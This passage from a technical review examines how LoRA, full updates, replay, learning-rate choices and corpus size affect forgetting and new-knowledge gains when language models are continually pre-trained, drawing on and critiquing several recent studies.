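Across 20 fine-tuned models and eight places in the network, forgetting had a correlation of 0.71 with the Procrustes residual and −0.76 with CKA. The rank correlation with the residual is lower, at 0.57, which suggests that extreme cases such as PiSSA account for part of the 0.71. The measures also fail to separate LoRA from the full update, which caused slightly more forgetting but distorted the activations slightly less.

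Huang and colleagues call these measures diagnostics, not a causal theory. Distortion could cause forgetting, or a poorly chosen learning rate could cause both. The measures could still help developers identify badly damaged models, but they won't show which of two methods is better when the results are close.

### A model of LoRA that can be solved exactly

In real language models, it is hard to tell whether LoRA protects old abilities because of its low rank, its slower start or the state of the model beforehand. Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, study a network simple enough to follow mathematically. A fixed "teacher" network supplies the correct answers for each task, and a "student" network learns to reproduce them. The student's output is

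ŷ = Σ hₖ g(Jₖ·ξ/√N),

where ξ is a random input of N numbers, Jₖ holds the weights of hidden unit k, g is a smooth activation function and hₖ is the unit's weight in the output. The student learns the first task with ordinary training of all its weights. It then learns the second either by a full update of J or by LoRA on a frozen J. Each task has its own output weights, and those of the first stay frozen during the second, so any forgetting comes from changes in the shared hidden layer.

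When N is very large, random differences between training examples average out, so a small set of equations can describe how the student's weights align with each teacher's. These alignments determine the error on both tasks throughout training. Simulations with 1,000 inputs closely matched the equations.

In the main setting, the full update quickly raised the error on the first task. LoRA kept more of the old alignment and finished with a similar error on the second task. However, it learned more slowly at first because its update starts at zero and takes time to build up.

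LoRA interfered less than a full update only when the student had not yet specialized on the first task. Early in training, the student's hidden units respond to mixtures of the teacher's units. After much longer training they specialize, and individual student units come to match individual teacher units. In a specialized student, LoRA reused these units for the new task and caused as much forgetting as a full update, even when both had learned the same amount.

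Raising the rank improved learning on the second task only up to about rank 5, and each teacher had five hidden units. Forgetting kept growing up to rank 10, the highest tested. Nobody knows at what rank learning would stop improving on a corpus of real text. In Biderman and colleagues' continual pre-training on code, LoRA still learned more at rank 256 than at rank 64.

The effect of task similarity on forgetting depended on the student. The unspecialized student forgot most when the tasks were moderately similar. Very different tasks interfered less because they used nearly separate directions, and very similar tasks because they could share what the student already knew. In the specialized student, forgetting for the same amount of learning fell steadily as similarity rose. A developer therefore can't assume that text closer to the old data is always safer or always riskier.

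In a larger network, a low rank didn't keep LoRA's update away from the parts most important for the old task. Marchetta and colleagues trained an image classifier on 50 kinds of objects and then taught it new ones with LoRA. The share of the update that fell on those parts was no lower than chance at any rank. LoRA still caused less forgetting than a full update when both learned the new classes equally well.

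The theory covers a two-layer network, and the experiments that went beyond that setting used only images, so the theory can't predict how much a language model will forget. It is also unclear whether a finished language model resembles the specialized student or the unspecialized one. Marchetta and colleagues consider the unspecialized case realistic because developers usually stop training before specialization is complete, but that is less obvious for models trained on trillions of tokens.

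### Repeated updates

Keeping a model current takes many updates. If a developer merges each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next, any intruder dimensions stay there. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on six classification tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the model after each task and starting a new one. Before testing the model on a task, they retrained the output layer for that task so that a mismatched layer would not count as forgetting.

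LoRA and the full update learned the first task equally well, but LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks much faster at every rank. The lowest ranks, which had the most intruder dimensions, lost the most. Each new task added more intruder dimensions, while the fully updated model kept most of its original structure. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore advise against merging a sequence of LoRA updates and suggest keeping separate adapters.

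In Pandey's experiment with BERT, the two methods ranked in the opposite order, but LoRA seems to have learned very little. Shuttleworth and colleagues' test is more informative because both methods started from the same performance. However, its ordering of LoRA ranks by forgetting conflicts with Marchetta and colleagues' theory, in which higher ranks forget more. That theory covers only a single LoRA update, so merging several updates may explain the difference, but neither study tests this.

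The evidence closest to continual pre-training comes from *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (2026), in which Yao, Chen and colleagues trained models on eight domains in turn, making several passes over 200,000 tokens from each. Some domains were ordinary text, such as encyclopedia articles, medical abstracts and books, while others were collections of test questions or film reviews. Their aim was to promote GAIN, their own alternative to LoRA. GAIN learns one scaling factor for each number that enters the attention output matrix, which makes it a close relative of (IA)³.

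The table shows their results for Mistral-7B as changes in perplexity relative to the original model, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Domain, in training order | LoRA, just after this domain | LoRA, after all eight | GAIN, just after this domain | GAIN, after all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | −30.9% | +44.4% | −23.1% | −22.1% |
| Medical abstracts | +0.1% | +21.8% | −1.2% | −0.8% |
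| Financial text | −7.8% | +50.6% | −5.0% | −4.7% |
| Books | +11.2% | +52.0% | −0.3% | +0.3% |
| Medical exam questions | −8.7% | +19.3% | −4.6% | −4.2% |
| Passages from novels | −8.6% | +57.6% | −6.5% | −6.2% |
| Film reviews | −15.4% | +18.6% | −6.9% | −6.9% |
| Everyday situations | −19.0% | −19.0% | −9.3% | −9.3% |

With LoRA, the model ended up worse than the original on all seven earlier domains. Its gain on encyclopedia articles had almost disappeared after training on two more domains and had become a loss after three. The average final loss on the seven domains is 38%, although the paper's summary gives 28%.

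The learning rate of 0.001 was probably too high for LoRA on Mistral, which became worse at predicting books immediately after training on them. In a separate test with medical abstracts alone, the same rate raised perplexity on those abstracts by 5.4%, while a rate of 0.0003 lowered it by 3.7%. Mistral is also the model in which Xie and Alanwar found intruders in almost every layer.

Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, on the full sequence at the lower learning rate. This reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Perplexity on encyclopedia articles was 19.7% below the original model's after training on them and 8.5% above it at the end of the sequence. With the higher rate, it went from 25.2% below to 31.0% above. Five of the seven earlier domains finished worse than in the original model at the lower rate, compared with six at the higher rate.

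GAIN is stable partly because it learns less. On GPT-2 Large, it lowered perplexity on each new domain by an average of 10.8%, compared with 21.4% for LoRA. A larger version, which also scales activations in the feed-forward modules, allows a fairer comparison because it learned as much as LoRA (21.9%) when trained at a higher learning rate. It lowered perplexity on earlier domains by 6.7% relative to the original model, while LoRA raised it by 17.9%. These results favor GAIN over LoRA on these small datasets, but with only 200,000 tokens per domain, they are weak evidence about runs of billions of tokens.

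Yao and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their results. They argue that LoRA causes forgetting because it can produce outputs outside the space spanned by the old matrix's columns, while scaling can't. But square weight matrices normally have full rank, so their columns already span every possible output, and LoRA can't leave that space either. The change in the strongest directions is more relevant. After training on all eight domains, the ten strongest directions in the LoRA model had an overlap of 0.53 with the original ones, compared with 0.91 for the larger version of GAIN.

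The sequence also had no full update for comparison. In a single-domain test, a full update of Mistral on 200,000 tokens did even worse than LoRA, raising perplexity by 62% on the new domain and by 220% on unrelated text. Because that run failed, it doesn't show how a well-tuned full update would perform. It is still unknown whether merged LoRA updates cause more forgetting than repeated full updates in continual pre-training.

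### Models that have trained for a very long time

The state of the model before an update also matters. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied whether long training makes language models harder to teach, and whether a larger model avoids this. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in turn, five billion tokens at a time. After each cycle through the languages, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese.

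All the models eventually learned more slowly. The decline began after the first cycle for the 5-million-parameter model and after the seventh for the 83-million-parameter model. Larger models improved more before declining. For the largest, the measure of learning speed improved by more than 1.5% over its value after the first cycle. These effects are small, even after hundreds of billions of tokens.

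The researchers fitted the start of the decline with

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where T is the number of five-billion-token blocks and P the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so a larger model gains time but doesn't escape the problem. The formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with seven billion. The second figure extrapolates to a model 22 times as large as any they tested.

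If the formula holds, Llama-2-7B, which was pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens, would reach the point of decline after about 350 more updates of 20 billion tokens each. Low-cost updates are therefore unlikely to cause this kind of plasticity loss by themselves, though a developer may start from a model that is already close to that point.

Three of the smaller models also became slower learners when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so switching between languages was not the only cause. For the 27-million-parameter model, learning fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. The researchers also looked for changes inside the models, such as larger weights, inactive units, and attention that was too diffuse or too concentrated, but none consistently matched the decline. All the training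 used full updates, so the experiments don't show whether LoRA would preserve the ability to learn for longer.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare their formula with findings by Springer and colleagues (2025) on what they call overtraining. One-billion-parameter models pre-trained on more than 2 trillion tokens performed worse after fine-tuning than models with less pre-training, while seven-billion-parameter models showed no consistent decline after 2 trillion tokens. Both results fit the formula, but a lower score after fine-tuning has two possible explanations. The model may have learned less from the new data, or the same update may have done more damage to abilities that the new task relied on. In the second case, longer pre-training would make the model more fragile, as if it had increased the curvature of the old loss. A LoRA recipe that worked on an earlier version of a model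 could then cause more forgetting on a version with more pre-training, even with the same architecture and number of trained parameters.

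## What happens when the new corpus is small?

A small corpus doesn't necessarily make a model forget more. In one experiment, six models each trained on about six billion tokens of recent web text and kept their average score on general tests within 0.01 of the original. Three of them also trained on nearly seven times as much text, which added little. In another experiment, models trained on 9,171 encyclopedia pages for several epochs. They gained facts and then lost them, and their general scores fell from the first epoch onward. The number of tokens seems to matter less than how varied they are and how often they are repeated.

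### Three effects of limited data

A small corpus contains fewer statements of each fact. Suppose a developer keeps a random 5% of a large collection. A fact that appears in 100 of the original documents has a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of disappearing from the sample, while a fact that appears in ten has a 60% chance. Rare facts are therefore more likely to be lost, and these are often the ones the developer wanted the model to learn. Even a fact that survives may appear in only one wording. A model trained on "Ana Costa became mayor in 2025" may complete that sentence correctly but still fail when someone asks who runs the town.

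When text is scarce, developers often train on it several times. Repeating one sentence ten times is different from training on ten sentences about the same fact, because after the first pass the model can lower its loss by memorizing the exact wording. The training loss may then keep falling while the loss on other text from the same field stops improving. The extra passes also move the weights further from where they started, which puts old abilities at risk.

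A small corpus is also likely to come from only a few sources, such as one newspaper or one online forum. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting everything regular about its text, including spelling, layout and tone, so the model learns the style of those sources. This effect depends more on the sources than on the number of tokens, since a large corpus can be just as narrow if it is all program code.

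### Forgetting after large updates

The amount of forgetting after training on large corpora provides a baseline for judging small ones. Harmon and colleagues used 12 benchmarks covering nearly 100 subjects to compare general Qwen2.5 models with Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which were continually pre-trained on very large specialized corpora. Forgetting was low to moderate, occurred across all kinds of knowledge, and was slightly lower in larger models. The specialized training rarely improved performance in other subjects.

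The mathematics models forgot significantly more than the coding models. Some of this difference may come from the test, because the 7B mathematics model had a context window of only about 4,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the others.

Some of the measured forgetting was a change in how the models answered. Without examples in the prompt, a coding model asked, for instance, who was president of the United States might respond and then add program code, often with the answer inside it. Adding examples reduced the problem. So even an enormous corpus can change a model's style.

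### The stability gap

General ability can drop early in continual pre-training and then recover, a pattern known as the stability gap. Researchers first described it in image classifiers. *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap* (2025), by Guo, Fu and colleagues, reports it in language models. They trained OpenLlama-3B on 50 billion tokens of medical web text and tested it every five billion tokens. Its average score on four medical tests fell over the first five billion tokens, then rose above its original level. Its average on common-sense tests followed the same V-shaped curve.

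Perplexity on medical encyclopedia articles fell throughout the run, so the model got better at predicting medical text even while its test scores were dropping. Guo and colleagues saw similar V-shaped curves with legal text and with a much smaller model, Pythia-410M, trained on general web text.

Guo and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the gradient into a part that fits the new material and a part that preserves old abilities. In the image experiments, the second part came from replayed old data. Medical web pages also contain plenty of ordinary language, which they treat as a kind of built-in replay. This fits the curvature argument. At the start of the update, the loss on old data is nearly flat, so the gradient does little to protect old abilities. Once training has raised that loss, it has a slope, and ordinary sentences in the new text push the weights partly back down it.

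If this explanation is right, a developer who trains on little text could stop just when scores are lowest. However, the learning rate could also explain the drop in scores. Guo and colleagues raised it over the first tenth of training and then lowered it. In a run of 50 billion tokens, it would peak after five billion, around when the scores were lowest. In a run planned for only five billion tokens, the learning rate would already have fallen by the end, so the run might not end with scores at their lowest.

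By contrast, in Biderman and colleagues' continual pre-training on code, where every run had a complete schedule, retention dropped early and never recovered. A developer therefore can't rely on longer training to restore it.

The medical scores are also weak evidence of a gap. The original model scored about 25% on three of the four tests, which is what random guessing would score on four-option questions. Those scores had little room to fall, so most of the drop in the average probably came from the fourth test. The drop in common-sense scores is better evidence that general ability suffered.

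### Several passes over a chosen subset

Guo and colleagues' remedy is to train for several epochs on a smaller, carefully chosen corpus. They ranked web pages by how predictable they were under a simple word-sequence model trained on descriptions of 6,000 medical terms, and kept the most predictable ones. These made up 82% of a five-billion-token mixture, and the rest was general text in roughly the proportions used for the original pre-training. Four epochs came to 20 billion tokens, or 40% of the original training budget.

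| Continual pre-training of OpenLlama-3B | Tokens processed | Average medical score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 36.2 |
| Whole medical corpus, one pass | 50 billion | 37.4 |
| Same, with the top five layers frozen | 50 billion | 37.6 |
| Same, with the bottom five layers frozen | 50 billion | 36.5 |
| Chosen mixture, four passes | 20 billion | 40.7 |

The chosen mixture raised the score by 4.5 points, almost four times the gain from the whole corpus, with less than half the training. Common-sense scores also improved. In law, the same recipe raised the average from 35.5 to 39.7, compared with 37.4 after one pass over 50 billion tokens.

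This doesn't show that repetition is better than new text, because the recipe changed several things at once. It used more relevant pages and added general text, which is a form of replay. Guo and colleagues also drew a new sample for each epoch, so the later passes weren't exact repeats.

The size of the subset also affected the results. With one billion tokens, the model did better at first but overfitted and got worse in later epochs. With ten billion, it recovered more slowly from the early drop. Five billion worked best, and scores peaked in the fourth epoch. These figures apply to one 3B model in one field, whereas Pythia-410M did best with seven passes over 11 billion tokens of general web text.

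The recipe was less successful on Llama-3-8B, whose average medical score fell slightly after continual pre-training. Guo and colleagues suggest this was because they didn't know the proportions of its original training data. After fine-tuning on the medical tasks, however, the model scored 76.7, compared with 70.8 for a version that had first trained on the full 50 billion tokens. More than four-fifths of that gap came from one test, MedMCQA, so the gap is weak evidence of better medical knowledge in general.

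### Facts learned and lost again

A developer can't tell from a falling loss whether the model is learning the facts in a small corpus. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, tested this with 100 people and places. They collected the current Wikipedia page for each and related pages that mentioned it often, 9,171 documents in total. One of their models, OLMo 7B, had been pre-trained on older versions of these pages, so the style was familiar and mainly the facts were new, which should have made learning easy.

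They trained chat versions of OLMo 7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B on this raw text with LoRA. After each epoch, the models answered ten questions about each person or place. The score was the share of words from the correct answer that appeared in the model's response. Perplexity fell steadily in every model, but the factual scores rose and fell. OLMo's score peaked at 49% in the second epoch of a LoRA run that penalized large changes from one epoch to the next, then declined within a few epochs.

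Mousavi and colleagues counted a subject (a person or place) as learned when its average score reached 60%, and as forgotten when it later fell below that. Many subjects crossed this threshold repeatedly. These counts probably exaggerate how unstable the knowledge was, because 60% is close to the best these models can do. Even with the correct page in the prompt, they averaged only 58% to 70%, depending on the model and on how common the subject was. A small change in wording could therefore turn a "learned" subject into a "forgotten" one.

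The same problem affects their conclusion that models barely learn about rarely mentioned people and places. At the best checkpoint, OLMo's score had risen by 9 points on rare subjects and 7 on common ones. The 1B Llama had gained 11 points on rare subjects and 12 on common ones. The models seem to have learned similar amounts about both groups, but rare subjects started from lower scores, so fewer of them reached 60%.

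Supplying the pages at question time worked at least as well as training on them, even when a search system had to find the right page among all the documents. On rare subjects, this raised the 8B Llama's score by 11 points, compared with 3 for the best continual pre-training run. A developer who only needs a model to answer questions about a few thousand documents may therefore not need to update the weights.

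General ability also declined. Scores fell in the first epoch and stayed down, both on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and on questions about social situations. The only training method that prevented this was a strong penalty for departing from the original model, and it also prevented most of the learning.

Mousavi and colleagues trained the 1B Llama for 100 epochs on only the 100 main pages. Factual scores peaked between the third and fifth epochs and then collapsed, while perplexity kept falling and then levelled off. General scores dropped sharply within the first ten epochs and never recovered.

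So a developer who repeats a small corpus should test the model on the facts after each epoch and keep the best checkpoint, because the loss won't show which one that is. The experiment had no full update or larger corpus for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from LoRA, repetition or narrow data. These were also chat models trained on raw text, and some may have become worse at following the test instructions.

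### Six billion tokens of recent web pages

Results were much better with a larger and more varied corpus. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training six base models on web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training data ended. The models were OLMo2 (1B and 7B parameters), Llama-3.2 (1B and 3B), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-1B. Most of the pages came from crawls between March 2024 and June 2025. A filter that scores pages for educational value kept six billion tokens, or 40 billion with a lower threshold.

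The test of new knowledge used true-or-false and multiple-choice questions taken from daily news. The score was macro-F1, which gives each possible answer equal weight and so penalizes a model that keeps choosing the same one. The table shows the change from the original model to the best full update.

| Model | News after the cutoff | News before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | +0.09 | +0.06 |
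| Gemma-3-1B | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.01 | −0.01 |

When Öncel and colleagues repeated the training for two models, scores moved by up to 0.015, so the smallest changes may be due to chance. The models with the most pre-training for their size tended to gain least, but Llama-3.1-8B didn't fit this pattern, and the correlation across six models wasn't statistically significant.

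Average accuracy on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model, though individual scores moved more. OLMo2-7B lost 0.06 on CommonsenseQA and 0.04 on basic arithmetic, and gained 0.05 on a reading test. (A stable average can also hide many changes in individual answers.)

The 40-billion-token version of the corpus gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma about the same news scores as the six-billion-token version, and OLMo2-1B gained only another 0.02. Training Gemma for seven passes over the smaller version worked no better than one pass, and did little harm beyond lowering its arithmetic score from 0.53 to 0.50. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to explain the damage in the Wikipedia experiment.

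In Öncel and colleagues' comparison, adding 34 billion tokens of lower-scoring text to a six-billion-token corpus wasn't worth the compute. They conclude that quality matters more than quantity, but the comparison doesn't quite show this, because the larger corpus used the same filter with a lower threshold and so included the high-scoring pages as well. Model performance had also levelled off within the first third of training, so perhaps any six billion tokens from the same crawls would have been enough. A random sample of equal size would have tested this.

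### How much of the gain was new knowledge?

The models also improved on news published after their training text ended. Öncel and colleagues wrote further questions from these later pages, and the average score on them rose by 0.028. This is close to the average gain of 0.027 on news from before the cutoff, and about two-thirds of the 0.043 gain on news from the period the new text covered. Most of the improvement may therefore come from better handling of news questions or more recent background knowledge, rather than from learning the specific facts.

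A second experiment points the same way. The researchers divided the new text into three half-year periods and trained Llama-3.2-3B on one after another.

| Date of the news | Original model | After text from early 2024 | After text from late 2024 | After text from early 2025 | All the text at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 | 0.538 |
| Early 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
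| Late 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.554 |
| Early 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 | 0.591 |

The first update raised the score on early-2025 news by 0.059, even though it included no text from 2025. It raised the score on news from early 2024, the period it did cover, by only 0.024. Training on the 2025 text added just 0.013 to the early-2025 score, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

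The results from the sequence of updates are more encouraging about stability. After three updates, the model scored almost the same on old news as the original model, and its final scores were close to those from training on everything at once. Repeated updates therefore don't always cause growing damage, at least over three rounds.

The improvement also persisted after fine-tuning. When Öncel and colleagues fine-tuned the original and updated versions of OLMo2-7B on the same instructions, the updated version answered 53% of the news questions correctly, compared with 48% for the original.

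### Learning rates and LoRA

Öncel and colleagues also report that the best learning rate for news was about a tenth of the best rate for general ability. They tested this only on Gemma, using rates from 0.000001 to 0.0003. News scores peaked at 0.00003, while the average general score peaked at 0.0003, reaching 0.52 compared with 0.46 for the original model.

But over 90% of this rise comes from two of the 13 tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy went from 0.38 to 0.62. These figures add up to 1, as they would if the model had switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. On SciQ, a science test, accuracy doubled from an unusually low 0.43 to 0.86. The average of the other 11 tests hardly changed, and both HellaSwag and arithmetic got worse. The high learning rate probably changed how Gemma responded to certain test formats more than it improved general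 ability, so this result isn't a good reason to raise the rate.

On Gemma, LoRA at rank 128 scored 0.52 across all the news questions, compared with 0.51 for the best single-pass full update, and its general average was similar. Rank 32 reached only 0.49. LoRA's best learning rate was 0.0003, ten times the best rate for the full update, which matches the ratio Thinking Machines Lab found in fine-tuning. On Llama-3.2-3B, the score for news after the cutoff rose from 0.484 to 0.540 with a full update, 0.534 with rank-256 LoRA and 0.525 with rank-128 LoRA. Scores on older news were almost identical. LoRA saved memory but no measurable time.

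In Biderman and colleagues' experiment, LoRA needed about five times as much code as a full update to learn the same amount. In Öncel and colleagues' study, it learned about as much as a full update from the same text. They tried several LoRA learning rates on Gemma, and the models also seem to have absorbed little new information, so an adapter had less to store. For modest changes like these, a partial update seems to work well with a small corpus.

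### Recrawled pages as hidden replay

Öncel and colleagues attribute the low level of forgetting mainly to overlap with the old training data. Web crawlers revisit pages, and only 30% to 40% of the addresses in these crawls were new. Some of the remaining pages had changed, but many probably hadn't, and the models may have seen them in pre-training. So the new corpus contained a good deal of old material, even though the researchers hadn't added any on purpose.

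This explanation is likely, but it is untested because no run left out the recrawled pages. Öncel and colleagues argue that removing the overlap is infeasible for most models because their training data are secret. OLMo2's data are public, though, so a test on that family should be possible.

Low learning rates must also have helped. The best rate for both OLMo2 models was 0.000001. Training OLMo2-1B on the same six billion tokens at about 26 times that rate lowered its score on CommonsenseQA from 0.57 to 0.47 and on arithmetic from 0.85 to 0.79, and left its overall news score slightly below the original model's. These losses occurred even though the training data still included the recrawled pages.

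The Wikipedia experiment also used text that was much like the old training data, but general scores still fell. It used only encyclopedia articles about 100 subjects, while the web crawl covered far more topics and styles. Hidden replay may therefore protect a model only if the repeated text is as varied as the abilities the developer wants to keep. A small corpus of legal judgments or hospital notes would offer little such protection.

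### A dialect from 86.6 million tokens

Khan and colleagues trained three models on a Québec French corpus about a seventieth the size of the smaller web corpus. They used rank-16 LoRA for three or six epochs and added no older data. They tested the models on four tasks in Québec French and four in standard French, covering skills such as grammar, definitions of regional expressions and the sentiment of reviews. They report improvement on the dialect tasks with minimal losses in standard French, and say the gains depended heavily on which texts were in the corpus.

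The gains were uneven. After three epochs, CroissantLLM, a bilingual French and English model with 1.35 billion parameters, had not improved on at least three of the four dialect tasks. It scored 32.84 on one grammar test both before and after training, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer, so the test can't show whether it learned any of the dialect. Perplexity on Québec French dropped sharply in the first epoch for all three models, but Khan and colleagues caution that the text they used to measure it overlapped with the training data.

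The adapter was probably large enough for the corpus. At two bits per parameter, a rank-16 LoRA adapter on Llama-3.1-8B can hold about 84 million bits. The corpus contains roughly 87 million bits of new information if each token carries one bit, though unfamiliar dialect text may carry more per token.

The learning rate is a more likely limit. Khan and colleagues used 0.00001, a thirtieth of the best LoRA rate for Gemma in the web experiment. The losses in standard French may therefore have been small partly because the models changed so little. At a higher rate, the models might have learned more of the dialect but perhaps lost more standard French.

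### Rewriting a small corpus

Another way to get more from a small corpus is to have a language model rewrite it, as Yang and colleagues proposed in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*. Their method identifies the people, places and ideas in a document, then prompts a model to write new passages about how they are connected. The model being updated can then train on many wordings of each fact instead of repeating the same sentence every epoch.

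Back and colleagues' experiments with research papers offer some indirect support for the idea that varied wording helps, since models learned more from questions and answers made from the papers than from the raw text. But the experiments used fine-tuning rather than continual pre-training, and the models were also tested with questions, so the gain may have come from the matching format instead of the more varied wording.

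Rewriting also takes compute. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it with a full update, so rewriting adds at least a third to the compute if the same model generates the text and trains on it. If the model generating the text is ten times as large as the one being trained, generation takes more than three times as many operations as training.

Rewriting can't recover facts that the small corpus left out, and any mistakes the writer makes become part of the training data. It may also replace the style of the original text with the writer's own. That might help with medical facts, but for Québec French it could remove the spellings and expressions that the model was supposed to learn.

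## Which measures protect old abilities, and at what price?

Replay, which mixes old text into the new, is the best-tested way to protect old abilities in continual pre-training. It can add from 1% to about 50% to the compute a run needs. Other measures penalize changes to important weights or correct the finished update. They need much less compute and little or no old data, but almost all the evidence for them comes from fine-tuning. In some of those experiments, shrinking or trimming a finished update restored most of the old ability and lost hardly any of the new.

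### Why replay improves the trade-off

If a share r of the training text is old, training lowers the combined loss

(1 − r)L_new + rL_old.

Replayed text, like the ordinary sentences in a medical corpus, pulls the weights back only once the loss on the old data has risen. The pull grows fastest in the directions where that loss rises most steeply, so replay most strongly limits the changes that would most harm old abilities.

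The two-weight example illustrates this, assuming the new loss again has a curvature of 2 in each weight. Without replay, training moves both weights by 0.5. The last column shows how much old ability is lost when training without replay stops early at the same gain.

| Replay share | Gain on new loss | Cost on old loss | Cost when stopping early at the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
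| 5% | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

With 25% replay, the first weight, where the old loss is steep, moves by only 0.19, while the second moves by 0.43. Stopping early limits both equally. Replay therefore moves the model to a better trade-off curve, which early stopping can't do. The first few per cent of replay also sacrifice the least gain for the forgetting they prevent. A share of 5% cuts forgetting by a third and the gain by only 2%. These figures assume that training continues until the weights settle and that the replayed text covers every ability the developer wants to keep.

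### Re-warming the learning rate

Pre-training usually ends at a low learning rate. Continuing at that rate may teach the model little from the new text, but raising it again, known as re-warming, increases forgetting. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) re-warmed the learning rate, decayed it again, and replayed some old data. The paper used 5% replay when moving from one English corpus to another, and 25% when moving from English to German. The updated models performed about as well as models retrained from scratch on the old and new data together. The paper tested both shifts at 405 million parameters and the English one also at 10 billion.

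Those new corpora held hundreds of billions of tokens. A low-cost update uses far fewer and could end during the early drop in old abilities, so the recipe may need changes. Some of Öncel and colleagues' models did best with very low learning rates, so a developer with a small corpus should try several peak rates before copying the one from pre-training.

Some corpora may need much less replay. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found that a training mixture with 1% old data prevented forgetting of the pre-training text. They call this fine-tuning, but they trained on raw text with the next-token objective, so the result is evidence about continual pre-training.

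If old text makes up a share r of the training tokens, keeping the same amount of new text increases the total number of tokens by a fraction r/(1 − r). That is 1% more for a share of 1%, 5% more for 5%, and 33% more for 25%. For a full update of Llama-2-7B on 20 billion new tokens, these shares add about 19, 97 and 610 GPU-hours. If the total budget is fixed, the old text replaces some of the new text, and the model learns less new material.

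### Forecasting the right share

A scaling law could let a developer choose the share without trying many. Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, fitted one to continual pre-training runs in which models trained on English and Arabic learned French. The models had from 241 million to 8.1 billion parameters, and the replay shares were 10%, 25% and 50%. For the loss on the old languages, they use

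L_old = E + A/N^α + B·r^ν/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ + F/P^η.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the update, r the replay share, and P the number of pre-training tokens per parameter. The tiny constant ε stops the fourth term from becoming infinite at r = 0. The remaining letters are constants that have to be estimated from training runs.

The fourth term explains why a small amount of replay can have a large effect. Each tenfold increase in r divides this term by the same factor, but raising r from 0.1% to 1% takes up an extra 0.9% of the training text, while raising it from 1% to 10% takes up another 9%.

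Goffinet and colleagues fitted a slightly longer formula for French to models with 15 and 31 pre-training tokens per parameter. It predicted the French loss of models with 279 tokens per parameter with an average error of 0.7%. An earlier law that did not include the amount of pre-training was off by 3.4%.

They then used the fits to plan an update of the 8.1-billion-parameter model that would raise the old loss by at most 2% and bring the French loss to 1.8 or lower. The plan that needed the least compute used 8.9 tokens per parameter with 34% replay, or 72 billion tokens in total. About 24.5 billion of those are in English and Arabic, so replay adds about half to the compute needed for the French text alone.

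This forecast has no uncertainty estimate, and it can't show whether 1% would have been enough, because the lowest share in the data was 10%. The formula is also doubtful at low shares. For any fixed r, it predicts that the old loss falls as the run gets longer, because D appears only in the denominator. That may be realistic when at least 10% of the text is old, but the formula can't describe forgetting that builds up during training. A developer can still use the same approach, testing lower shares on small models before paying for the large run.

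### Choosing what to replay

If a developer can store only a few old examples, the choice of examples may matter. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, keep the most surprising ones, meaning those with the highest average loss per token. They expected these to be easy to forget and to have a strong effect on training.

The main test was to fine-tune T5, an older language model, on 15 small tasks in a row with LoRA, keeping 2% of the examples for replay. Without replay, final accuracy was 4.2%. Random replay raised it to 69.1% and surprise-based replay to 72.1%, compared with 76.3% for training on all tasks together.

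Most of the three-point lead came from how the random method allocated memory. It ignored the boundaries between tasks, whereas the surprise-based method stored the same number of examples from each task. When Hazard and colleagues also gave random selection equal quotas, the lead shrank to 0.9 points with one replayed example for every two new ones, and was 1.7 points with one for every sixteen. They also mention two earlier studies in which selecting by surprise did worse than random selection.

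Surprise made no difference in their one small test of continual pre-training, which trained the model on raw text from five fields, including biology and philosophy.

| Training | Average perplexity | Biology | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.0 | 25.6 | 22.5 |
| One field after another | 23.1 | 33.0 | 12.0 |
| With random replay | 15.7 | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| With surprise-based replay | 15.7 | 13.8 | 13.4 |
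| With surprise-based replay and averaging | 11.6 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| All fields together | 12.0 | 9.1 | 13.6 |

Replay prevented the loss in biology but slightly weakened learning in philosophy, which was probably the last field in the sequence. The best result came from a second measure, averaging, in which a slow copy of the adapter moves 0.5% of the way towards the trained one after each step. No run combined averaging with random replay, so averaging alone may account for the whole improvement. The test also covered only the five new fields, not the model's original abilities.

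Averaging can fail when a run is short. In the fine-tuning test, a slow adapter that moved only 0.1% per step reached about 58% accuracy, compared with 76% at 0.5%. The sequence had only a few hundred steps, too few for the slower adapter to catch up.

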